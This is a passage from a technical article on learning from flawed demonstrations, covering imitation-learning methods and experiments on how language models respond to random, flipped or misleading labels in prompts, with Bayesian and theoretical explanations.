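4. Calculate the loss, update the policy, and return to step 2.

Since π(a′ | x) = Z × R(x, a′), the loss for one demonstration splits into two parts:

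log(1/Z) + Σ R(x, a′) × log(1/R(x, a′))

The first part penalizes the policy for putting probability on actions beyond the permitted distance from the person's action. The second part is the entropy of R, which is lowest when the policy settles on a single action. Together they reward the policy for settling on any one action within that distance, even if it isn't exactly what the person did.

For example, suppose three drivers steer 8, 10 and 13 degrees to the left in almost identical situations. A flexible clone may learn a separate angle for each situation. If Δ is 3 degrees, any angle from 10 to 11 degrees is close enough to all three, so the clone can use one angle for all of them. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, which favors this simpler solution.

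When Δ is zero, Counter-BC is the same as plain cloning. If Δ is large enough to include every action, any confident policy has the lowest possible loss, however little it resembles the demonstrations. Sagheb and Losey recommend a value between 0.2 and 0.5 after rescaling the actions to a standard range, with larger values for less skilled demonstrators. In their tests, Counter-BC could do worse than plain cloning when Δ was too large.

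The experiments used noisy simulated demonstrators and real people, including 20 volunteers. Counter-BC improved on plain cloning by 10% in driving through an intersection, 39% in balancing a pole, 21% in moving a can with a robot arm, and 2,370% in car racing. The car-racing figure is probably so large mainly because the plain clone raced so badly. The volunteers also used a joystick to play air hockey with a real robot arm, and the robot hit the puck more often on average when it learned from them with Counter-BC.

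The methods performed about equally with noise-free demonstrations. When the simulated demonstrator usually acted perfectly but sometimes added a random error, a method that favors the most common action occasionally performed best.

Counter-BC is less suited to errors that all go in the same direction. If everyone steers 2 degrees too far left, a policy that does the same is just as consistent as one that steers correctly, so the loss does not favor the correct one. It also has trouble when more than one action is right. If some people pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, it will probably learn only one of the two. Sagheb and Losey likewise expect that when demonstrators have different goals, the method would probably learn one task and lose the other.

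### Written critiques

A low score doesn't show what was wrong with an action or what to do instead. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces scores with short texts, each covering how far the task has progressed, whether the action was good, and how the movement should change. For example, when a robot has to push two blocks to their targets, the text can identify which block to approach next.

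They first train a language model to predict the critique from a situation and an action, using good and bad demonstrations. They then freeze this model and use it to train a policy on the expert demonstrations. Besides the usual cloning loss, the policy incurs a penalty if its action makes the expert's critique less likely than the expert's own action does:

max(0, loss on the expert's critique given the policy's action − loss on the same critique given the expert's action)

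The bad demonstrations affect the policy only through the language model, which learned from them how critiques of good actions differ from critiques of bad ones. Yang and colleagues report that their method consistently outperformed earlier methods across eight tasks in navigation, games and object handling.

The critiques come from a program rather than from people watching the robot. The program measures things like the distance to an object, then selects ready-made phrases using rules designed for the task. Much of the extra information therefore comes from what the designers already knew about doing the task well.

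### When a mistake looks like a goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a person's behavior alone, without this kind of extra information, is not enough to work out what they wanted.

One model explains a person's behavior with a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. A planner and reward function fit the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

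For any policy π and any reward, some planner produces π when given that reward. The simplest example is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. More observation can't rule this planner out, because it fits even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand that Bob can beat only with two particular cards, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. Two explanations fit:

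- Alice wants to win money, and she judges from the cards that her hand is probably better.
- Alice wants Bob to win, and she judges from his confidence that his hand is probably better.

The same action fits two exactly opposite goals. In real life, we might find out which goal Alice has by watching her when she knows Bob's cards. But that would rely on assumptions about how people pursue their goals, and the argument concerns an observer who makes none.

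We can't distinguish a person's goal from its opposite by choosing the simplest explanation of their behavior, because reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the description. One of the simplest explanations gives the person a reward of 1 for whatever they do, which means they never make mistakes. Plain cloning in effect treats its demonstrator this way.

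Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation we would find reasonable is more complicated than these, since it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. This part is a conjecture, and how simple an explanation is depends on the language used to describe it. The problem of reversed goals remains even if the conjecture is false.

The same ambiguity affects the labeller who marks every review of a horror film NEG. The labeller may be misreading the reviews or using NEG to mean "not for our audience". Asking for confidence scores helps only if we assume the scores reflect the labeller's real opinion, because giving a score is also behavior.

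Armstrong and Mindermann think the problem may be solvable. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope the rest can be inferred from a few such assumptions and enough data.

A common assumption is that people choose each action with probability proportional to exp(its value). Under this assumption, if Alice calls nine times as often as she folds in the same situation, calling must be worth log 9, or about 2.2 units, more to her than folding. Her occasional folds count as mistakes, and the reversed goal no longer fits her choices.

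But under this assumption, a mistake she makes every time counts as a strong preference. Researchers have therefore also modeled particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimated them together with the person's preferences. This can recover the goal if people err in the way the model describes, but otherwise it can give a confident wrong answer.

A user could provide some of the same information in a prompt, for example by marking an example as doubtful, and a language model's prior might supply some of it too. Each source depends on its own assumptions:

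| Source of information | What has to be true for it to help |
|---|---|
| Several demonstrators | They make different mistakes, so the right action is the most common one |
| Confidence scores | The scorers recognize mistakes, and someone demonstrated the right action |
| Rankings | Whatever separates the better runs from the worse ones is what the user cares about |
| A small clean set | It really is clean, and it resembles the rest of the task |
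| Rewards | They measure what the user wants, and the learner can safely try things out |
| Closeness to the intended action | Errors are small and don't all go in the same direction |
| Written critiques | The critic knows what a better action would be |

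## What language models do with wrong labels in the prompt

Since 2022, researchers have put wrong labels in prompts to test how a language model combines its prior with the examples. The experiments from 2022 to 2024 used models that are now obsolete, but they still matter because each exposed a weakness in the one before, and some of the same weaknesses appear in newer work.

### Random labels

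Min and colleagues began the debate in 2022 by testing six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Their prompts usually contained 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

The experiments also included prompts in which every label was wrong, since about half of the random labels in a two-way task are right. With these prompts, the model GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification. Models still scored higher with all-wrong labels than with no examples. In the other three combinations of model and task type, the all-wrong prompts gave between 92% and 100% of the benefit of correct examples.

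If the labels hardly matter, the examples must help in some other way. They also show the model the kind of input text, the allowed answers and the format. When Min and colleagues kept the random labels but replaced the texts with unrelated sentences, scores fell by a further 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups.

In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared individual answers from four instruction-tuned models with and without five examples, to separate two ways examples can help. Examples can turn an unusable answer, such as "neutral" in a task with two other labels, into a usable one, or they can correct a usable but wrong answer. Much of the benefit came from making answers usable, and a detailed instruction that listed the allowed labels did about as well as the examples.

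Wrong labels hardly reduced this benefit, but they made the examples less useful for telling the classes apart. For example, "Waste of time. Label: POS" gives the wrong sentiment but still shows that the answer should be one of two short words. This probably explains much of the 2022 result.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label experiment and rejected the claim that labels barely matter. Accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability, so in a two-way task it doesn't change if the probability of the right label falls from 0.90 to 0.54. They therefore also measured log likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. The same fall lowers the logarithm by 0.51.

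That happens to be the average loss they found for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMa-2 on SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews. The same model did worse with random labels on all nine of their tasks, and lost 0.80 on sorting news articles by topic. Smaller models usually lost less. Falcon 7B, for example, lost 0.20 on SST-2. On some tasks a model did no better than guessing even with correct labels, so random labels could not make it worse.

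Kossen and colleagues suggest four reasons why the earlier study found so little damage. It didn't look at probabilities, and some of its models may have been close to guessing on some tasks. It usually stopped at 16 examples, although the damage grows as the prompt gets longer. Only one of its models had more than 20 billion parameters, and larger models react more strongly to random labels.

Another task, chosen because no model could have seen it in training, was to identify who had written each of a set of private messages between two of the paper's authors. Every model except a small instruction-tuned one beat chance, which is possible only by using the labels in the prompt.

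The newer *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* repeated the original experiment on seven models of roughly a billion parameters, including some that don't use the standard transformer architecture. Here too the scores depended on the share of correct labels, so small models can evidently be sensitive to labels. When no more than a quarter of the labels were correct, adding examples made performance worse.

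### Flipped labels

Random labels are a poor test of whether a model copies systematic errors, because they contain no rule to copy. Of 32 random labels in a two-way task, about 16 will fit the usual meaning of the labels and about 16 the reverse. A model that ignored the labels would fall back on its priors and score well, but so would a model that used the labels and detected no pattern in them.

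If all 32 labels are flipped, every example supports the same wrong rule. The model that ignores labels should keep its usual accuracy, while the model that infers the rule from them may drop to near zero. A score of around 50% is harder to interpret, because the examples have weakened the influence of the model's prior but the model isn't reliably following the flipped rule.

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues flipped an increasing share of the example labels in prompts for six binary classification tasks. Each prompt had 16 examples per class, and they scored the answers against the true labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% when all the example labels were correct and 22.5% when all were flipped, so it gave the demonstrated wrong answer 77.5% of the time. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every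 answer it gave with correct examples.

Wrong labels barely changed the predictions of small models. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models, including one with 175 billion parameters, fell no lower than about chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges as models get larger, even though larger models presumably have stronger priors.

They found a similar pattern when they replaced the labels with words unrelated to the task, such as "foo" and "bar". The prior is little help with such labels, and small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, two of OpenAI's Codex models scored close to chance, while a third, code-davinci-002, scored above 80%.

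Kossen and colleagues disagree with both parts of the conclusion about flipped labels. In their experiments, smaller models changed their predictions and could follow flipped labels more often than chance. They filled each model's context with as many examples as would fit, which may explain some of the difference in results.

They also found that large models don't fully override their priors. The models' predictions became more confident with more flipped examples, but their confidence leveled off well below what it reached with ordinary labels. Telling the model in the prompt that the labels were flipped helped at first, but stopped helping as examples accumulated.

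Flipped labels seem to be hard to learn because of what the labels mean, not because of the rule itself. When Kossen and colleagues used A and B as labels, models learned "A is negative, B is positive" about as easily as the reverse. The models learned either version more slowly than the ordinary labels but faster than the flipped ones.

The two groups differ less than this suggests. Even text-davinci-002 hadn't fully reversed its answers. Its score of 22.5% is far below chance, but still some way above the 9.7% that full reversal would give. Large models can follow a flipped rule most of the time while their prior still affects the result.

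The position of the wrong labels also matters. Kossen and colleagues built prompts in which half of the examples had ordinary labels and half had flipped ones, with either half first. The models' predictions leaned toward the rule that came last. If a labeller gets tired and starts making mistakes, those mistakes may therefore do more damage at the end of a prompt than at the beginning. In behavioral cloning, by contrast, the loss is a sum over the demonstrations, so it doesn't depend on their order.

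### How further training changes the response

Instruction tuning makes a model less likely to follow flipped labels. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM, a base model, with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, at three sizes. With every label flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, so it followed the examples in 69% of cases. Flan-PaLM's accuracy did not fall below chance at any size.

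Instruction tuning apparently improved the model's ability to learn a labelling from examples, since Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM on the test with "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points at the smallest size. It apparently also strengthened the model's reliance on what the labels mean, and when the examples conflicted with that meaning, the model followed the meaning.

This is an improvement for someone who mixed up POS and NEG by accident, but not for someone who swapped them on purpose.

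Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained models to rely more on the examples in the prompt. They point out that in an ordinary instruction-tuning prompt, the instruction and the labels also indicate the task. If the instruction asks for the sentiment and the labels are "positive" and "negative", the model can answer correctly without learning anything from the examples. Symbol tuning removes the instruction and replaces the labels with arbitrary numbers, words or strings of letters, so the model has to infer the task from the examples.

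They applied it to Flan-PaLM, using 22 datasets and about 30,000 different symbols. They then flipped all the labels in a set of two-way tasks that the models hadn't trained on. The training raised the share of answers that followed the flipped labels by 26.5 points for the smallest model and by about 34 for the two larger ones, although no training prompt had contained flipped labels.

That big change brought the average only to about chance. On a few datasets the symbol-tuned models followed the flipped rule well over half the time, which Flan-PaLM hadn't done on any. Overall, they followed the flipped rule about as often as the original PaLM models did, or slightly more often.

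Symbol tuning also lowered the smallest model's performance by 6 to 7 points on ordinary prompts with meaningful labels, while the larger models gained between 1 and 4 points. The training took only 1,000 to 4,000 steps. A model's size and original training data therefore don't fix how it responds to a systematic error in its prompt, and developers can shift that response in either direction with fairly little training.

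### Newer small models

Krishna Kumar ran the flipped-label test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025. The table shows the accuracy of six of them on SST-2, scored against the true labels.

| Model | No examples | 8 correct | 1 flipped | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 90.5% | 91.9% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
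| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90.4% | 92.5% | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.8% | 94.0% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 64.7% | 52.1% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 84.2% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 87.0% | 80.7% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B (instruction-tuned) | 94.1% | 90.7% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B (instruction-tuned) | 89.6% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |

With eight flipped examples, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the demonstrated wrong answer 52.6% of the time. The flipped examples clearly affected the model, since its accuracy was 92.5% with eight correct ones. But 52.6% is too close to chance to show that it had adopted the flipped rule. The base version gave the demonstrated wrong answer 62.6% of the time, which is better evidence of adopting the rule.

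Results from the two Llama models also support the earlier finding on instruction tuning. The base model followed flipped labels more often than the instruction-tuned model on four of the five two-way tasks. The exception was paraphrase recognition, on which the instruction-tuned model also did worse with correct examples.

Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot learn flipped labels from a few examples. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but the measure's definition guarantees that result. The accuracy figures support the weaker conclusion that most of these models didn't reliably follow the flipped labels after eight examples. Several were still changing fast when the experiment stopped, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy fell 21 points between the fourth example and the eighth. The prompts in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*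 contained 32 examples.

Another difference may have made the models less likely to follow the wrong labels. Krishna Kumar's prompts all began with an instruction that described the task in the usual way. For film reviews, it told the model to classify the sentiment as POS or NEG. The examples then contradicted the instruction, so a model that kept giving the true label was doing what the user had explicitly asked for.

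Model size is a poor predictor of how strongly models in this group react to flipped labels. On SST-2, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model hardly reacted, while the 1-billion and 12-billion models both reacted more.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* concludes, contrary to Krishna Kumar, that even models of about a billion parameters can learn flipped labels. But its evidence is that the models score higher with examples than without them. A model that answers from its prior gets most questions wrong when the flipped labels count as correct. If examples raise its accuracy from 20% to 50%, it is still doing no better than a coin toss. The two studies may well be describing similar behavior.

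Two papers from 2025 also suggest that models can learn flipped labels, but with difficulty. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, a model learned flipped labels for financial news, a task with three labels, but needed substantially more examples than it did to adopt a persona. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, prompting did badly on the task with reversed answers, although the model could learn it through fine-tuning.

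### Prompts with only one label

A prompt can mislead a model without containing a flipped rule. Liu found that small base models almost never answered "dog" after eight examples that were all labelled "cat". Qwen3 8B still got 42% of the dog descriptions right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but none when all eight were.

A single example with the other label can prevent this. It raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came just before the question, but had no effect at the start of the prompt. Liu also tried doubling the number of examples to 16 on one model, which didn't help.

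Instruction-tuned models had the same problem when they received the examples as plain text. The usual chat format, which separates the user's message from the model's reply, reduced the gap between one-label and balanced prompts to 18 points for one model and reversed it for another. Liu tested only these two models, so it's hard to say how today's chatbots would respond.

The same experiments also tested random labels. With four possible labels, three models scored between 78% and 92% when the examples were balanced and correct, and between 45% and 73% when the labels were random. The drop is much larger than the 0 to 5 points reported in 2022, though a random label in a four-way task is wrong three times out of four. The models still scored far above the 0% they got when all the examples had the same wrong label, so the lack of variety lowered scores more than the errors did.

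Users might create such prompts by accident. A program that picks the stored examples most similar to a new review could easily return eight negative ones. If the new review is positive, the model may misclassify it even though every example is labelled correctly.

### Correct examples that look wrong

Qiu and colleagues show that demonstrations with correct labels can reduce accuracy as much as those with flipped labels. When they rewrote all 32 reviews in the prompt with negations and updated the labels to match, accuracy on ordinary SST-2 sentences fell from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama 2 7B.

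They checked whether the models had lost track of the task. Every example came with an instruction to do sentiment analysis. In a separate test, they replaced reviews with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east," which hurt performance only mildly.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models treated reversing the sentiment as part of the task. For example, "I can't say that this film is wonderful" is correctly labelled negative. But a model that gives too much weight to "wonderful" and too little to "can't" would read the sentence as positive, so the label would look flipped. A prompt full of such examples would then teach the model to flip labels, even though every label is right.

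Larger and newer models were affected much less, and the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected on SST-2. The pattern was similar on logic puzzles, in a test that added irrelevant facts to the examples and shuffled the premises. On the hard puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, while Qwen3.5 27B fell only from 87.1% to 86.6%.

Larger models often do worse than small ones when the labels are flipped, but better when the labels are correct but the examples are odd. Both results would make sense if larger models are better at working out what the examples demonstrate.

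These experiments give mixed evidence that the last examples count most. With 28 of the 32 reviews rewritten, Llama 2 7B did worst when the four untouched reviews came first, which would be expected if it gave more weight to later examples. Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 92.8% with the untouched reviews first and 85.2% with them last.

### Frontier and reasoning models

Published flipped-label tests on recent frontier models seem to be rare. None of these experiments includes a leading closed model from 2025 or 2026, so extrapolating from them to current models is risky. The early results suggest that larger models follow a flipped rule more readily, while instruction tuning makes them resist it. Today's frontier models are far larger than most of the models tested and have had far more post-training. Which effect is stronger may depend on the developer, as the symbol tuning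 results suggest.

Reasoning models complicate this further because they can write about the conflict before they answer. A model might write that every label is reversed, then either follow the new rule or treat it as a mistake.

The one clear test is in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a broad study of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Given prompts with mislabelled examples from SST-2, the model followed the wrong labels despite its ability to reason. It wrote its longest reasoning when 75% of the labels were wrong, perhaps because such a prompt fits neither the ordinary rule nor the reversed one, which makes it harder to explain than a prompt with every label flipped.

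Some of the study's other experiments fit this explanation. DeepSeek-R1 also reasoned for longer about confusing sentences, such as "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did", which sounds fine at first but makes no sense. On average, it used over 1,000 more tokens on these sentences than on straightforward versions of them. But it often wrote 1,000 tokens or more about the straightforward versions too, sometimes repeating itself, so lengthy reasoning doesn't necessarily mean that it has recognized a conflict.

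Even correct examples can hurt reasoning models. *From Harm to Help* (2025) gave five such models high-quality worked solutions before questions from a mathematics competition and a difficult science test, and their scores fell. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, got worse as the number of solutions increased. It had been trained on DeepSeek-R1 solutions in the same style as those in the prompt, so an unfamiliar style can't easily explain the drop. A test of wrong examples on a reasoning model therefore needs a comparison with correct examples. If researchers compared wrong examples only with no examples, they could blame the errors for a drop that any examples would have caused.

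## Why a model follows some wrong examples and overrules others

Wrong labels can have very different effects. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 followed 32 flipped labels most of the time, while several small models mostly kept to the labels' usual meanings after eight. A common explanation treats in-context learning as inference, in which a model has to work out what kind of text it is reading to predict how the text continues. Some kinds were far more common than others in its training data, so a few wrong labels may be too little evidence that the text is a rare kind.

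### Weighing the possible readings

Suppose a prompt contains film reviews labelled POS or NEG, and there are three ways to read the labels:

- **Normal:** the labels have their usual meaning, and the labeller slips 10% of the time.
- **Random:** the labels come from a coin toss, so half of them are wrong.
- **Flipped:** the labeller has swapped POS and NEG and slips 10% of the time, so 90% of the labels are wrong by the usual meaning.

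Each reading has a prior and a likelihood, which is the probability of the labels in the prompt if that reading is true. Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior, the reading's probability given the labels:

posterior = (prior × likelihood) / (sum of prior × likelihood over all readings)

Suppose the priors are 94.9% for normal, 5% for random and 0.1% for flipped. I made these numbers up, but a sensible reader would probably rank the three in this order. If the first label is wrong, multiplying each prior by the probability of a wrong label gives 0.949 × 0.1 = 0.0949 for normal, 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for random and 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 for flipped. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.1208, gives posteriors of 78.6%, 20.7% and 0.7%. The table continues the calculation for prompts in which every label is wrong.

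| Wrong labels in a row | Normal | Random | Flipped | Chance that the next label is the true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 5.0% | 0.1% | 88% |
| 1 | 78.6% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 81% |
| 2 | 41.6% | 54.8% | 3.6% | 65% |
| 3 | 12.0% | 78.8% | 9.2% | 51% |
| 4 | 2.4% | 80.6% | 16.9% | 44% |
| 7 | under 0.1% | 45.0% | 55.0% | 28% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 12.3% | 87.7% | 15% |

Without the random reading, flipped would become the most likely reading at the fourth wrong label. Normal starts 949 times as likely as flipped, and each wrong label favors flipped by a factor of 9. Three wrong labels give a factor of 729, which isn't enough, and four give 6,561. With the random reading included, it takes seven wrong labels, because carelessness also explains a run of them fairly well and is much more common than a deliberate swap.

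Scattered errors have little effect. After eight right labels and two wrong ones, the "normal" hypothesis has a probability of about 99%. After five right and five wrong, the "random" hypothesis has a probability of 90%, but the next label is still slightly more likely to be the true one, at 54%. A model in that position would be much less confident but keep most of its accuracy, which fits what Kossen and colleagues found with random labels.

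An ideal reader would overrule a few slips but adopt a systematic error after a handful of examples, even if the error affects only one kind of case. Suppose the reading "normal, except that every horror film gets NEG" also has a prior of 0.1%. The prompt has eight correctly labelled reviews of other films, plus some favorable reviews of horror films labelled NEG. With three of these horror reviews, the normal reading is still more likely, at about 55%, but with four, the horror rule reaches 84%.

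A clone trained from scratch has no such prior. An untrained network has some built-in preferences, but none of them connects "Waste of time" with NEG. The normal and flipped readings therefore start out equally likely, and one wrong label makes flipped nine times as likely as normal. Eight right labels and two wrong ones would still lead both learners to the normal reading. The learners differ most when there are few examples or when the errors are consistent with each other.

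### Predicting the next label or giving the best answer

A model can recognize an error and still repeat it. Suppose a base model continues a forum post by someone who has written "definately" five times. The best prediction for the sixth time is "definately", even if the model knows the correct spelling. A model trained to predict what comes next should reproduce a careless author's mistakes, and it should do so more closely the better it identifies the author. As with the two demonstrators who were each right 90% of the time, always choosing the most likely output removes random slips but not the systematic misspelling.

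The training target also affects when a model should switch to the flipped labels. A model trained to predict the next label should switch at the fourth wrong one, even though the flipped reading is then only 17% likely. The random reading favors neither label, so the flipped reading only has to be more likely than the normal one. A model trained to give the answer the user wants should switch later. If the labels are random, the user presumably still wants the true sentiment, and if they are flipped, the swap may be deliberate. The model should therefore keep giving the true label until the flipped reading passes 50%, at the seventh wrong label.

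*Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) analyzes this choice of target mathematically. In its framework, one algorithm generates the record of situations, actions and rewards that the model receives as input, and an "expert" supplies the actions that the model learns to output. The paper proves that, with enough data, the trained model imitates the expert's average behavior given the record.

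If the expert is the algorithm that generated the record, the model learns to imitate that algorithm. If the algorithm performs badly, so does the model, however much data it gets. If the expert instead supplies the best action in each situation, the model learns Thompson sampling, even if a poor algorithm generated the record. Thompson sampling is a standard method that picks a possible task at random, in proportion to its posterior probability, and takes the best action for that task.

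Poor data still has a cost. For n training records of T steps each, the bound on the gap between the model's total reward and its target's grows with

T² × √(R/n)

along with a factor for the size of the model class and a term for how well that class can represent the target. R measures how differently the target and the data source behave. It equals 1 when they are identical, so imitating a bad source is easy but pointless. When the model learns the best actions instead, a bad source can make R large, and training then needs more records to reach the same accuracy.

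### A model trained to correct its examples

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, built a model with the second kind of target, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. Its training works as follows:

1. Draw a task at random, such as a room with a goal in an unknown place.
2. Collect a record of actions and rewards in that task. The actions can be random, expert or anything in between.
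3. Pick a situation and find the best action there.
4. Train the model to predict that action from the situation and the record.

After training, the model can read a record from a new task and act on it. In one test, the task was to find a hidden goal in a 10-by-10 grid, with a reward of 1 for each step spent at the goal. Records of random wandering had an average total reward of 1.1. Given such a record, the model earned an average of 61.5 on goals not seen in training. If the wanderer had reached the goal, the model went straight there.

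Another method, Algorithm Distillation, trains a model on the learning histories of a reinforcement learning program. It did well when given expert records but worse than the Decision-Pretrained Transformer when given random ones. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its training, which teaches the model to improve on the record but not necessarily to do as well as possible.

The rewards in the record are essential to this result. The probability of a record, given a task, is a product of two kinds of terms:

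P(record | task) = product over steps of P(action | history, task) × P(outcome | action, task)

Here, the history includes the current situation, and the outcome includes the reward. If the demonstrator knows nothing about the task beyond the history, the action terms are the same for every task and cancel out in Bayes' rule, so only the outcomes are evidence about the task. If the demonstrator knows the task, its actions are evidence too, and its frequent choices are probably good ones.

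Lee and colleagues prove a version of this result. Under idealized assumptions, any two sources of records without inside knowledge produce the same trained model, as long as they cover the same possible records. Lee and colleagues also trained a second model to pick the best of five slot machines, using records that included expert choices. The second model learned to act like an algorithm that avoids rarely tried options, whereas the first continued to resemble Thompson sampling. So a model can learn from its training data how much to rely on a demonstrator's choices.

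A prompt of labelled reviews has no rewards, so a language model has only its prior to check the labels against. People who label reviews usually know what the labels mean, and a model trained on their text may well learn to treat labels as expert choices. Post-training shifts the training target from likely answers toward good ones, which could help explain why instruction-tuned models follow flipped labels less often than base models do. But instruction tuning also changes the data and the form of the prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the target.

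The Decision-Pretrained Transformer also needs someone to supply the best actions during training. Lee and colleagues partly avoided this by using actions from a policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and these worked about as well. In many language tasks, good answers are harder to obtain.

### Retrieving a task and learning one

Three readings are far too few for a real model, which may encounter a task that matches nothing in its training data. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, study a model trained on many tasks. Each task is a linear function, y = w·x, and the tasks form clusters with similar values of w. They work out the best possible predictions and find that examples change these predictions in two ways.

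The examples make some clusters more likely than others, just as labels favored one reading of the film reviews. They also shift the center of each cluster toward the function in the prompt. If x is a single number and the labels contain no noise, the center moves from its original value w₀ to

(w₀ + kδs × w*) / (1 + kδs)

where w* is the function in the prompt, k is the number of examples and s is the average of x². The number δ is the variance of w within a cluster divided by the variance of the label noise in training. With δ = 1/16 and s = 1, the center moves halfway to the demonstrated function after 16 examples and 90% of the way after 144.

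Choosing between clusters can take far fewer examples. Lin and Lee call the early stage task retrieval, because the model mainly selects a familiar task. In the later stage, task learning, the model fits the examples themselves and its prior hardly matters. If an error resembles a familiar task, the model may therefore follow the correct version of that task at first and reproduce the error only later.

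Lin and Lee tested this on GPT-4 with an unfamiliar symbol. Each example gave two numbers between 10 and 99 and a result that followed the rule a(?)b = a+b+1, as in 73(?)80=154. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave the ordinary sum and how often it followed the demonstrated rule, calculated from the error rates they report.

| Examples | Ordinary sum | Sum plus one | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
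| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% | 34.5% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% | 29.8% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% | 3.7% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% | 1.9% |

Without examples, GPT-4 often said that it couldn't tell what the symbol meant. Two examples with "wrong" sums made it give the ordinary sum much more often, though neither example showed that sum. With eight examples, it mostly followed the demonstrated rule.

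The theory also predicts that random labels help at first, by pointing to the right task, and then do harm as the model starts to fit them. Min and colleagues had seen little harm from random labels in prompts with up to 32 examples. Lin and Lee extended that experiment to longer prompts with five newer models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, and errors began to rise. With correct labels, errors rose much later or not at all, so prompt length can't be the main cause.

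Correct examples can also lead a model to do the wrong task. Lin and Lee gave GPT-3.5 the English question "What is the color of apple?", followed by its Korean translation, and then asked "What is the color of banana?" The model should have translated the second question. Instead it replied in Korean that bananas are yellow, following the more familiar pattern of question and answer. More examples would probably have fixed this. GPT-3's score on a test of predicting the last word of a passage similarly fell from 76.2% with no examples to 72.5% with one, then rose to 86.4% with several.

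The analysis uses linear functions, which are very different from language, and assumes that the labels in the prompt follow some function exactly. It is therefore better suited to explaining a consistent error, such as adding an extra one to every sum, than occasional slips.

### Model size and noise

In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) suggest that larger models, despite presumably having better priors, are more easily misled because they can use more features. They analyze a very simple transformer trained on linear tasks and measure its size by r, the number of separate features it can use. The best small model uses only the features that vary most in the data, while a larger one also uses less important features and picks up any noise they contain.

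In film reviews, the important features might be words like "positive" and "negative", and the less important ones words like "even" and "just". Suppose a small model with r features already covers everything useful, and a larger one uses r′ features. After M examples, the larger model's extra error is approximately

(r′ − r)/M × (S + σ²)

where S is the variance of the correct answers and σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. With 10 features against 40, and 16 examples, the extra error is about 1.9 times (S + σ²). With 160 examples it is a tenth of that. If the small model misses something useful, the larger one may still do better overall.

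Shi and colleagues also tested Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on five binary classification tasks. As they flipped more of the 16 example labels, the larger models lost more accuracy, while the small ones changed little and rarely did worse than chance. In a separate test, they inserted an irrelevant sentence into each review. Llama 2 13B mostly gave weight to the original review, while Llama 2 70B gave weight to both the review and the inserted sentence.

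This theory probably explains only part of what happens with flipped labels. Its noise is random, so it can explain a fall to about chance, but not the scores well below chance that some large models get. The simple transformer also starts with no prior about what the labels mean, so the examples have none to override. A more natural Bayesian explanation is that larger models consider more readings, or extract more evidence from each example.

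Larger models can also be less sensitive to noise. *Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) trained small transformers on problems of the form z = ax + by, using arithmetic that wraps around at 29. The model sees examples of x, y and z and has to find z for a new pair (x, y) without being told a and b. If a = 2 and b = 6, the pair (1, 2) gives 14, and (3, 5) gives 36, which wraps around to 7.

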